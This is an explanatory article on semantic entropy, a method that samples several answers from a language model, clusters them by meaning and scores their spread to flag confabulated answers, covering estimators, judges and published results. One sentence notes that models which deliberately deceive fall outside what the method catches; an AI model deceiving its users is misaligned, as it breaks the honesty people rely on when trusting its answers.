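# Semantic entropy as a detector of confabulations in language model answers

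## What confabulation is and what the method measures

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. A program asks the model the question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups. The score is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and when it is high, the model has probably made them up. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method, and an article in *Nature* extended it a year later. The method needs no answer key and no further training of the model, so people can use it on questions they can't answer themselves.

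### How a model comes to give different answers

Language models generate text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes each step. The model processes the tokens it has so far (the question, any instructions and any answer text already generated) and computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each one. It uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the step repeats with the longer text as input.

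The decoder can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Most chatbots instead draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, because greedy decoding tends to give dull and repetitive text, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, whose entire sequence of numbers is determined by a starting value, the seed. The same seed, model, input, decoder settings and numerical environment produce the same text. A different seed may change a token, and every later token then depends on it, so an unchanged model can give two answers to the same question. Hydari and Iqbal add that on a commercial service, the way the provider batches requests can also shift the probabilities slightly before any draw.

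Temperature controls how random the sampling of each token is. The decoder divides every raw score by the temperature before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and at 2 they become about 47, 33 and 19 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100 percent and selection becomes deterministic, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes in its background section.

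The choice of temperature matters when comparing repeated answers. Near zero, all the samples agree, so comparing them is pointless. If it is too high, the samples scatter even on questions the model usually gets right. Kuhn and colleagues measured both effects on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. As they raised the temperature, the answers grew more diverse and less accurate, and their score separated right answers from wrong ones best at an intermediate value of 0.5. That result comes from one family of models, and 0.5 has not become a convention. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), for example, sampled at 1 in *Semantic Entropy Probes*.

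### Confabulation and other hallucinations

A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a fluent model output that is false or unsupported, whatever the cause. Kossen and colleagues trace the word to work on summarisation, where it meant only text unfaithful to the document being summarised. It has since spread to almost every kind of error, and even specialists use it loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers from five leading conferences with the word in their titles and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error.

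The Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML), where the method originated, narrowed the problem to one kind of error, confabulation. OATML's blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which accompanied the *Nature* article, defines confabulation as making something up for no reason. The test is to ask the same question again with a different random seed and see whether the answer changes. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* gives the example of asking a chatbot where the Eiffel Tower is. It will very likely answer Paris, but if asked often enough, it may at some point answer Rome. Rome is then a confabulation, an arbitrary wrong answer that tends to go away when someone asks again.

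Other hallucinations recur when the question is asked again. For example, a model that learned a false fact in training can repeat it under every random seed. OATML's researchers list three kinds of failure that their method will not catch: models that learned wrong facts or a wrong style of reasoning in training, models whose training does not generalize to a new setting, and models that deliberately deceive. They think these involve different mechanisms and need different remedies.

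Even with these excluded, OATML reports from its experiments that confabulation is a major component of language model errors. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University in Australia who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that the *Nature* article "only covers one little corner of this space". These views conflict less than they seem to, because OATML was counting errors on question sets and Verspoor was talking about hallucination in general.

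The seed test is easy to overinterpret. The random draw determines which answer appears, but it isn't really the cause of the error, because answers vary only when the model has spread its probability over several of them. Greedy decoding would hide the variation without making the model better informed. The test is also more informative about a question than about any single answer to it. If four samples give Naples, Rome, Berlin and Paris as the capital of France, Paris is right by luck, and the variation is still a good reason to distrust all four. Variation alone does not prove error, because some questions have many right answers. For example, a request for the name of any French city should produce different replies.

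Kim and colleagues, a group that again includes Yarin Gal, use "confabulation" in almost the opposite way. They took each question a model got wrong and asked it again in 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and under five decoder settings. If any attempt produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion, after the psychological finding that people who know Noah built the ark will still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard. If no attempt did, and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. They base this on clinical usage, where the word describes false statements that patients with brain damage produce to cover missing memories. By their rule, the Eiffel Tower answer above is a semantic illusion, and a false fact learned in training, which OATML leaves out, is a typical confabulation. The two senses overlap when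 a model names a different wrong city each time and never the right one. The literature on semantic entropy uses the 2024 sense.

### Wording against meaning

If made-up answers vary, an obvious way to detect them is to sample several answers and measure how much they differ. OATML notes that people had tried this and that it did not work very well. The reason is that the same answer can be worded in different ways. Asked for the capital of France, one model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", while a weaker model might answer "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin". A program that compares strings of text finds three different strings in each set and gives both models the same score, whereas a program that compares meanings finds one answer in the first set and three in the second.

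OATML's researchers distinguish lexical or syntactic uncertainty, which is harmless variation in wording, from semantic uncertainty, which is variation in meaning and can signal a confabulation. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* that earlier approaches could not tell a model that was unsure what to say from one that was unsure how to say it. This problem gets worse as answers get longer. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all of those are nonsense, but a sentence still has far more acceptable phrasings than a one-word reply, so two samples of a full sentence will seldom match word for word even when they mean the same thing.

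The measure of spread is entropy, a quantity from information theory. It is the average surprise of an outcome, where rarer outcomes are more surprising and each outcome is weighted by how often it happens. If a model gives only two answers to a question, and each comes up half the time, the next answer is as unpredictable as possible. The entropy is then 0.69 on the natural-logarithm scale that Kuhn and colleagues use, which is the maximum for two outcomes. It falls to 0.33 if one answer comes up nine times in ten, to about 0.06 if it comes up 99 times in a hundred, and to zero if the answer never changes. With more than two outcomes, entropy is also highest when all of them are equally likely.

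Their worked example shows how grouping answers by meaning changes the entropy. When asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" 50 percent of the time, "It's Paris" 40 percent and "London" 10 percent. These three wordings have an entropy of 0.94, which looks like real uncertainty. But they have only two meanings, at 90 and 10 percent, with an entropy of 0.33. Entropy over exact wordings is called naive entropy, and entropy over meanings is called semantic entropy. Identical answers to the same question share a meaning, so grouping can lower the entropy but never raise it. The two measures are equal when the answers are all worded identically or all differ in meaning, and they differ when the model expresses the same meaning in several ways.

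The score does not depend on whether the answers are true. A model that answered "London" 90 percent of the time and "Paris" 10 percent would also score 0.33. The method assumes that wrong answers vary in meaning more than right ones, and the 2023 experiments give this assumption decent support. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an openly available model, and counted the distinct meanings. On TriviaQA, where the model had to answer from memory, questions it got right produced 1.89 meanings on average and questions it got wrong produced 3.89. On CoQA, where the model answered questions about a passage it was given, the figures were 1.27 and 1.77. Because correctly answered trivia questions already produced nearly two meanings on average, a second meaning among ten samples is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

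One explanation, from Kossen and colleagues, is that semantic entropy can detect confabulations because language models have roughly calibrated uncertainty. If training has left a model with a firm answer, that answer gets most of the probability and is usually right; otherwise, the probability spreads over whatever sounds plausible.

### Where the method came from

All the founding papers came out of OATML, Yarin Gal's research group in Oxford's Department of Computer Science. Lorenz Kuhn, Gal and Sebastian Farquhar published the first in 2023 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Kuhn and Gal followed with the *Nature* article on 19 June 2024, according to Kossen's profile page on the OATML website. The department's *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of AI* lists Farquhar, Kossen and Kuhn as joint lead authors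 of that article.

Kossen and colleagues describe the *Nature* article as the journal version of the 2023 paper, which slightly understates the changes OATML lists. The team moved to newer models, including GPT-4, LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, and to full-sentence answers. It revised the formula for estimating the entropy, added a discrete version that needs no token probabilities, and developed a way to check paragraph-length text. It also fixed subtle bugs in how the earlier code handled tokens, which the team says had made the 2023 results much worse. Anyone who quotes the 2023 figures, including the counts of meanings above, should keep those bugs in mind.

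In the third paper, also from OATML in 2024, Kossen, Jiatong Han and colleagues describe semantic entropy probes, small classifiers that predict the score from a model's hidden states without drawing the extra samples. They presented the paper at a workshop of ICML, a major machine learning conference.

Two of the authors held posts outside the university at the time. Farquhar has worked on DeepMind's safety team since 2022 while continuing to work with the Oxford group, according to OATML's *Sebastian Farquhar*. He describes himself as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind in his profile for a research training programme, MATS's *Sebastian Farquhar*. Gal was Director of Research at the UK's AI Safety Institute when the *Nature* article appeared, according to the University of Oxford.

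### What the score is for

OATML names three ways to use a question's score. The most direct is for a system to compute the score before it replies and decline to answer when the score is too high. This reduces the number of wrong answers, but the system also withholds a few that would have been right. The announcements from Oxford refer to legal and medical questions, where a careless error does more harm than a missing reply.

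Another option is to get extra help with the doubtful questions. OATML does not specify what kind, but Kossen and colleagues point out that looking up facts in an outside source works on a different principle from measuring uncertainty, so the two combine well. For instance, a system might search for documents only when the score is high and answer the remaining questions directly.

The last use is to flag individual claims in a longer text. A biography of a few paragraphs can be mostly accurate but contain one invented date, and a single score for the whole text would not show which claim was invented. The Oxford team therefore applied semantic entropy to separate claims, and reported that it could identify those likely to be wrong in short biographies that ChatGPT had generated.

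## Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Users of the method choose how many answers to sample, the sampling temperature, and how to decide whether two answers mean the same thing and so belong in the same semantic cluster. Published studies differ on all three.

### How many answers to draw, and at what temperature

The sampled answers are usually separate from the one the user sees. Kuhn and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step, to generate the answer they graded. They then drew a set of answers at random to compute the score. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, generated the graded answer at a temperature of zero.

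Beam search is a poor way to generate the set of answers because it produces answers that are too similar. When Kuhn and colleagues tried it, AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.735. AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

OATML says that sampling more answers is better but "5 or so is plenty", and that people can get away with fewer. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 on CoQA with three of the smaller OPT models. They found no significant improvement above 10 and used 10 in their remaining experiments. Two papers from 2026 tested methods related to semantic entropy. *Functional Entropy* (2026) applies the procedure to program code, and with five samples most of its models came within 0.01 to 0.02 AUROC of their ten-sample result. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum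 for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, replaced strict clusters with graded similarity and saw more benefit from going past five. Their average AUROC on four question sets was 0.729 with three answers, 0.775 with five, and 0.809 with both ten and fifty. Five answers are therefore a reasonable choice to save computation, and there is little reason to draw more than ten.

Small sets also make the score coarse. If the score depends only on the share of answers in each cluster, five answers can produce only seven values, because there are seven possible combinations of cluster sizes. Ten answers allow up to 42.

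In the 2023 study, a temperature of 0.5 worked best on both CoQA and TriviaQA, partly because of the grouping step. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage the model had been given, and the program could no longer reliably identify which ones meant the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 of its decisions by hand at that temperature and found 61 percent correct, compared with over 92 percent at lower temperatures.

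Later papers have mostly sampled at temperatures above 0.5. The 2024 paper on probes used 1, as did Li and Du, who also limited each draw to the 50 most probable tokens. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) drew five answers at 0.7. Like Li and Du, it used nucleus sampling, which restricted each draw to the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenHalDet* that differences in models, prompts and decoding make the published scores of hallucination detectors hard to compare. A higher AUROC in one paper is therefore weak evidence that its detector is better than another paper's.

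The samples need to be cleaned up before they are compared. Kuhn and colleagues gave their model ten example questions and answers before each TriviaQA question, which kept its answers short. The model sometimes continued the pattern by adding another question after its answer, so they cut off each text at markers such as "Q:".

### The two-way entailment test

The way to group answers that takes the least computation is to compare their text after removing differences such as capital letters. *Anchor and Check* (2026) matches short answers this way, and notes that the method counts paraphrases as different. Free-text answers need a test of meaning, but a program can group multiple-choice answers by the letter chosen, as *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) does.

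Kuhn and colleagues used entailment to group answers by meaning. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other.

Both directions of entailment matter because a specific answer entails a vaguer one. Suppose the question is where Marie Curie was born. "Warsaw" entails "Poland", but "Poland" does not entail "Warsaw", since someone born in Poland may have been born in Kraków. A test requiring only one direction would match "Poland" with both "Warsaw" and "Kraków", although the two cities are incompatible answers.

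The two-way test is stricter than most people's sense of a paraphrase. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reports on sentence pairs that annotators had labelled for several relations. Of the pairs they marked as paraphrases, only 64 percent were entailments in both directions, while 28 percent were entailments in one direction and 8 percent in neither. In one pair from the last group, one sentence was about getting something and the other about having a higher chance of getting it. A program that applies the two-way test perfectly will therefore put some answers that a reader would treat as the same in different groups.

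The judge needs to see the question with each answer. "Paris." on its own is not a statement, so it can't entail "The capital of France is Paris.", but it does as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn and colleagues therefore attach the question to each of the two answers and put a separator between the resulting texts. The judge, a program that classifies the relation between two texts, labels the result entailment, neutral or contradiction. They then swap the two texts and run the judge again, and the answers match only if both labels are entailment. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) drops the entailment test but still attaches the question to every answer, which it describes as important for short answers.

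### Building the clusters

The program goes through the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of each existing cluster. It adds the answer to the first cluster that matches, or starts a new cluster if none does. This algorithm is greedy, meaning that it never revises an earlier decision.

Take five answers to the question about Marie Curie, in this order: "Warsaw", "Paris", "She was born in Warsaw", "Poland" and "Warsaw, Poland".

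1. "Warsaw" starts the first cluster.
2. "Paris" does not match "Warsaw", so it starts a second cluster.
3. "She was born in Warsaw" matches "Warsaw" in both directions and joins the first cluster.
4. "Poland" fails against "Warsaw", because the entailment runs only one way, and fails against "Paris". It starts a third cluster.
5. "Warsaw, Poland" matches "Warsaw" and joins the first cluster.

The result is one cluster of three answers and two clusters of one. The pseudocode printed by Kuhn and colleagues needs an added instruction to stop after a match, because without it the code opens a new cluster for an answer it has already placed.

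The example took five comparisons, each requiring two runs of the judge, one per direction. In the worst case, no two answers match and the program has to compare every pair. That takes *M*(*M* − 1)/2 comparisons for *M* answers, or 10 for five answers, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. In the best case, all the answers match the first one, and five answers need four comparisons. Most questions produce few clusters, so the usual number is much closer to the best case.

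Checking only the first member of each cluster assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Real judges break this rule. For example, a slightly lenient judge might match "Warsaw, Poland" with "Poland" because they share a word, match it with "Warsaw" too, and still separate "Warsaw" from "Poland". The clusters then depend on which answer comes first.

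| Order of the five answers | Cluster sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw", "Paris", "She was born in Warsaw", "Poland", "Warsaw, Poland" | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| "Warsaw, Poland", "Warsaw", "Poland", "She was born in Warsaw", "Paris" | 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| "Poland", "Warsaw, Poland", "Warsaw", "She was born in Warsaw", "Paris" | 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 |

The answers and the judge are the same in all three rows, yet the highest score is about twice the lowest. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it did little harm in practice, because most of the matches they inspected were clear-cut.

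*Functional Entropy* measured the effect by recomputing the scores for ten random orderings of the samples, using 100 problems in each of two programming languages and answers from its strongest and weakest models. The AUROC of its entropy score varied by 0.02 to 0.05 across the ten runs. A simpler measure that involves no clustering, the share of samples that match the original answer, varied by 0.02 to 0.06. Order can't affect that measure, so its variation must come from the judge giving different verdicts on the same pair. This inconsistency may well explain most of the variation in the entropy score too.

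A program can remove the order dependence by judging every pair and then merging all answers connected by a chain of matches. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, builds its clusters this way. With the lenient judge above, every ordering would give clusters of four and one, because "Warsaw, Poland" links "Warsaw" to "Poland". But one wrong match can merge two large clusters. *Anchor and Check* similarly notes that when entropy is computed over ten samples, a single wrong merge can change the size of several clusters.

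### Choosing a judge

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large as the judge, a language model much smaller than the one answering the questions and trained on sentence pairs labelled for entailment. They labelled 300 cases by hand for each question set, and its labels matched theirs in 92.7 percent of cases for TriviaQA and 95.5 percent for CoQA (an appendix gives the second figure as 95.3). They don't report whether its errors were mostly wrong merges or wrong splits.

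Those rates are good for a single decision, but each question needs several. Ten answers that all mean the same thing require nine comparisons. At 92.7 percent accuracy, the chance of at least one mistake would be 49 percent if errors were independent. But errors probably concentrate on awkward questions, so fewer questions would be affected.

An entailment model can also fail on text unlike its training data. When *Functional Entropy* ran one on program code, the model put all the answers into a single cluster for over 80 percent of the Python and SQL problems. The entropy for those problems was zero whether or not the code worked, and the score was little better than chance.

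Another option is to ask a general-purpose language model whether two answers mean the same thing, which OATML calls the easiest alternative, though a bit more expensive. The Oxford team introduced this method for sentence-length answers in its 2024 work, and generally found that judging shared meaning was much easier for the model than answering the original question. The prompt can be very short. One in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) contains the question, two possible answers, and an instruction to respond only with entailment, contradiction or neutral.

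For code, *Functional Entropy* asked a language model whether two programs would produce the same outputs for the same inputs, and checked the verdicts by running the programs. Wrong merges were rare. In 96 percent of the Python clusters with more than one member, all members gave identical results. Wrong splits were more common, with 10 to 18 percent of equivalent Python answers falling outside the main cluster for their group. For SQL, the figures were 42 to 45 percent, but these are upper bounds because the test showed only whether each query passed or failed.

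The choice of language model as judge made a modest difference. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the smaller Flash-Lite changed the AUROC of the entropy score by at most about 0.01, while switching to GPT-4o-mini lowered it by up to 0.034.

Another method, which takes less compute, uses a sentence encoder to turn each answer into a vector, called an embedding. Two answers match if the cosine similarity of their vectors (a measure of how closely they point in the same direction) exceeds a cut-off. This avoids running a judge on every pair, but someone has to choose the cut-off. *HEDGE* tunes it automatically to maximise AUROC, which requires knowing which answers were right. One of the main attractions of semantic entropy is that it doesn't need this information.

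Embeddings are also weaker at telling apart answers on the same topic. "Paris" and "Rome" are both European capitals, so an encoder may place them close together even though the answers contradict each other. Li and Du tested this on the smallest of their four models by varying how much weight their method gave to entailment and embeddings. Average AUROC was 0.804 when it relied almost entirely on entailment, 0.794 when it relied almost entirely on embeddings, and 0.809 when it weighted them equally. The differences are small but in the expected direction. On each of the four models, an existing measure based on embeddings alone had the lowest average AUROC of the ten methods they compared.

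The case for embeddings is strongest in languages with few good entailment models. Datta and colleagues tested four models on questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They grouped the answers with LaBSE, an encoder designed to work across languages, and chose a cut-off of 0.75 after native speakers on the team evaluated the results. They also had to write separate prompts for each language, because the models often replied in English to questions in other languages.

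On questions about capital cities, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 58 percent in Hindi, 64 percent in Bengali and 66 percent in Urdu compared with English. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell only about a fifth to a quarter as much. This suggests that the method remains usable in these languages, although the cut-off probably needs checking again for any new language or encoder.

### Looser rules and soft clusters

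For longer answers, OATML replaced the strict two-way rule with "non-defeating" entailment. The definition is in the *Nature* article, not in OATML's post. The name suggests that two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other, so a neutral verdict in one direction would not prevent a match.

Such a rule suits full sentences, since two samples rarely include exactly the same details and the strict rule would separate them over any extra one. The looser rule would group "Poland" with "Warsaw", leaving clusters of four and one in the example above. It would also match "Poland" with "Kraków". If "Poland" came first, the greedy algorithm would put "Warsaw" and "Kraków" in the same cluster, even though they contradict each other. A looser rule reduces false splits but makes the clusters depend more on the order of the answers.

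Another approach replaces yes-or-no matches with a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of answers. "Warsaw, Poland" can then be close to "Warsaw" and somewhat close to "Poland" without having to join either. The program arranges the similarities in a matrix and computes an entropy from its eigenvalues, which take the place of the cluster shares in ordinary semantic entropy. Identical answers produce one dominant eigenvalue and an entropy of zero. Kossen, Gal and two other researchers published a method of this kind, Kernel Language Entropy, in 2024. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, it captures both the spread within clusters and the distance between them.

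Li and Du measure how similar two answers are by multiplying an embedding similarity by a two-way entailment score, then let each answer belong partly to several groups. They compared all methods on the same samples and averaged AUROC over four question sets.

| Model answering | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy | Li and Du's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.801 | 0.793 | 0.809 |
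| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.828 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.793 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.821 |

The gain over semantic entropy is consistent but small, between 0.008 and 0.026. Some of it may come from tuning, since Li and Du chose one setting because it scored best on these same four question sets. When they assigned each answer to a single group instead of allowing partial membership, AUROC fell from 0.809 to 0.794. However, that version did not use the greedy algorithm, and ordinary semantic entropy scored higher, at 0.801, on the same model. The evidence for soft clusters is therefore weaker than the table suggests. Someone setting up the method for the first time would lose little by starting with ordinary clusters and a good judge.

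### Wrong merges and wrong splits

Clustering mistakes come in two kinds, and they push the score in opposite directions. OATML gives a real example of each.

The answer to "Encephalitis is an inflammation of what?" is "the brain", but the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent. The difference would hardly matter in many contexts, but it does here because the central nervous system also includes the spinal cord. Suppose three samples out of five are "brain" and two are "central nervous system". The correct grouping has two clusters and an entropy of 0.67. Merging them into one cluster reduces the entropy to zero, so a model divided between two answers looks certain. Attaching the question to each answer is supposed to prevent this, but the judge still needs enough medical knowledge to distinguish the two answers in the context of the question.

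In the other example, the model gave a full date in some samples and only the year in others. The system put the dates in one cluster and the years in another, so the score wrongly indicated uncertainty. With the same three-to-two division, the entropy would be 0.67 when it should be zero. The strict rule separates these answers by design, because a year does not entail a particular day. Accepting one-way entailment would fix this case if the judge recognises that the date entails the year. Asking for the year in the prompt would also fix it, by giving all the answers the same level of detail.

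If the purpose is to catch confabulations, wrong merges are more dangerous than wrong splits, because a false score of zero gives no reason to check the answer again. A wrong split leads to an unnecessary refusal or an extra check. OATML strongly recommends that anyone who wants to use the method in production look at examples from their own use case. Wrong answers with scores near zero are a good place to look for wrong merges, and right answers with high scores are a good place to look for wrong splits.

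### Questions with several right answers

Even with perfect clustering, semantic entropy can give a false alarm when a question has more than one right answer. For example, when asked to "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," a model that always answers correctly might give "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half. Its semantic entropy would be 0.69, the same as if its answers were split evenly between a right one and a wrong one.

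That question comes from Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), who built a dataset to measure the effect in *Why Don't You Know?*. They used GPT-5 to write three versions of each of 539 questions and had human annotators check the results. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several right answers, and the third leaves out a key detail, so that the right response is to ask what the user meant.

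They then measured how much accuracy improves as a system refuses the most uncertain questions, on a scale where 0 is no better than refusing at random and 1 is the best possible ordering. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on questions with several. All 16 methods they tested scored lower on questions with several answers, where semantic entropy scored highest. The score for asking the model to state its confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262. Goloburda and colleagues cite an earlier finding that helps explain the drop. As the number of valid answers rises, the probability of the model's top answer falls, while the total probability of all the valid answers stays about the same.

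Semantic entropy also has trouble with questions that are missing a detail. It scored 0.444 when the researchers mixed these with the single-answer questions. Sampling can help, because the answers may differ depending on how the model interprets the question. But the model may also interpret it the same way every time, and then semantic entropy is low even though the model should have asked for the missing detail.

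If the model lacks the knowledge, the system should decline or look the answer up. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask the user to clarify, and if several answers are right, it can give any of them. A system can't choose among these responses from a single uncertainty score. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trains a separate classifier to detect ambiguous questions, using uncertainty scores, statistics about the clusters and the model's internal states as inputs.

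Rewording the question can remove some false alarms without extra training. The Civil War question originally read "What were the names of the two main factions in the English Civil War?", and a model that knows both names should give the same pair every time. This works when the full list is short. If the request is to name a desert animal, for example, any list will be incomplete, and two samples that list different animals will land in different clusters even if every animal is correct.

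## Computing the entropy

Once the answers are clustered, the program estimates each cluster's probability and calculates the entropy from those probabilities. There are several ways to do this, and they can give very different scores for the same answers.

### The definition

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the question and the tokens before it. For a question *x* and an answer *s* with *n* tokens:

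*p*(*s* | *x*) = *p*(*t*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁, *x*) × … × *p*(*t*ₙ | *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁, *x*)

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the probability of the answer is their product, 0.684. Programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately.

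The probability of a cluster *c* is the total probability of all the answers with that meaning:

*p*(*c* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*s* | *x*), summed over every answer *s* in *c*

Semantic entropy is the entropy of these cluster probabilities:

*SE*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*c* | *x*) log *p*(*c* | *x*), summed over every cluster *c*

The term −log *p*(*c* | *x*) is the surprise of a meaning. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

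In Kuhn and colleagues' example about the capital of France, the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. They compare this with a case in which "Paris", "Rome" and "London" have the same probabilities.

| Meaning | Probability | Surprise | Probability × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Three meanings* | | | |
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| Rome | 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.367 |
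| London | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.230 |
| **Entropy** | | | **0.94** |
| *Two meanings* | | | |
| Paris ("Paris", "It's Paris") | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| London | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.230 |
| **Entropy** | | | **0.33** |

"London" contributes 0.23 to the entropy in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the other two answers. They contribute 0.71 when they disagree and 0.09 when they agree.

These sums run over every answer the model could give, and there are too many to list, so the program has to estimate the entropy from a handful of samples.

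### Averaging over clusters or over answers

The estimate that Kuhn and colleagues print in the 2023 paper is an average over the clusters that turned up in the sample, where |*C*| is the number of clusters:

*SE*(*x*) ≈ −(1/|*C*|) Σ log *p*(*C*ᵢ | *x*)

For clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this formula gives (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.20. The correct value is 0.33, and two outcomes can't have an entropy above 0.69. The formula as printed gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one, so its average over many sets of samples doesn't equal the true entropy, although Kuhn and colleagues call the estimate unbiased.

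| Cluster probabilities | Semantic entropy | Average over clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.31 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.34 |

For any fixed number of clusters above one, the average over clusters is lowest when the probability is split evenly and rises as the model becomes more certain, whereas entropy should fall. The estimate can still separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, because it tends to rise with the number of clusters, and wrong answers come with more clusters.

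To be unbiased, the average has to run over the sampled answers, with one term for each answer:

*SE*(*x*) ≈ −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*c*(*s*ᵢ) | *x*)

Here *N* is the number of answers and *c*(*s*ᵢ) is the cluster that answer *i* belongs to. If nine answers out of ten fall in the larger cluster, the result is (9 × 0.105 + 2.303)/10 = 0.33. Over many sets of samples, a cluster with a probability of 0.9 supplies nine-tenths of the terms, so the average matches the definition if the program uses the true probability of each cluster.

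In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (2024), Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues identified the error and found that the 2023 code also averaged over clusters. They argue that the formula needs clusters drawn at random according to their probabilities, and that nobody can draw clusters directly. The second claim is a little too strong, because sampling an answer and looking up its cluster does draw a cluster at random, as long as the program keeps the repeats. The harder problem is that the cluster's probability is unknown.

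They recommend putting estimated cluster probabilities into the definition of entropy, and they compared this with the 2023 estimator on OPT models of four sizes. Their method raised AUROC by 0.014 to 0.023 on TriviaQA and by 0.015 to 0.027 on CoQA. On TruthfulQA, a set of just over 800 questions that the models answered in whole sentences, AUROC rose from 0.41–0.51 to 0.78–0.90, so the 2023 estimator had done no better than guessing. The correction probably brings small gains on short answers, and the TruthfulQA result suggests that the old formula is unreliable for full sentences.

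OATML gives the revised formula of the *Nature* article as follows, apart from the minus sign, which its post leaves out:

*SE*(*x*) ≈ −(1/Σ*p*ᵢ) Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

For clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.33. OATML says the new form gave much better results in its experiments, although mathematically it should have the same expected value as the old one. If the old code averaged over clusters, as Aichberger and colleagues report, the expected values differed considerably and the change fixed a mistake.

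When the sample is small, even the correct average over answers has a different expected value from the weighted form. Suppose a program draws ten answers and has access to the true probabilities of the two meanings, 0.9 and 0.1. In about 35 percent of sets, the rarer meaning never appears, and the weighted form gives 0.11. In nearly all the others, it gives the true value, 0.33. Its average is 0.25, so it is biased downwards. The average over answers is unbiased but varies more, because it depends on how many times the rarer meaning appears. Its root-mean-square error is 0.21, compared with 0.13 for the weighted form. The weighted form is therefore the better choice for a single question, despite its bias.

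Anyone using a software library's implementation should check which formula it uses. For example, LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy* lists two methods for estimating the entropy and describes the one named "mean" as the original paper's. Kossen and colleagues also give the average over clusters when they describe semantic entropy, but they use a different version in their experiments.

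### Estimating the probability of a cluster

The weighted form needs a probability for each cluster. The program can add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in the cluster, but it has to account for repeated answers and answers it never sampled.

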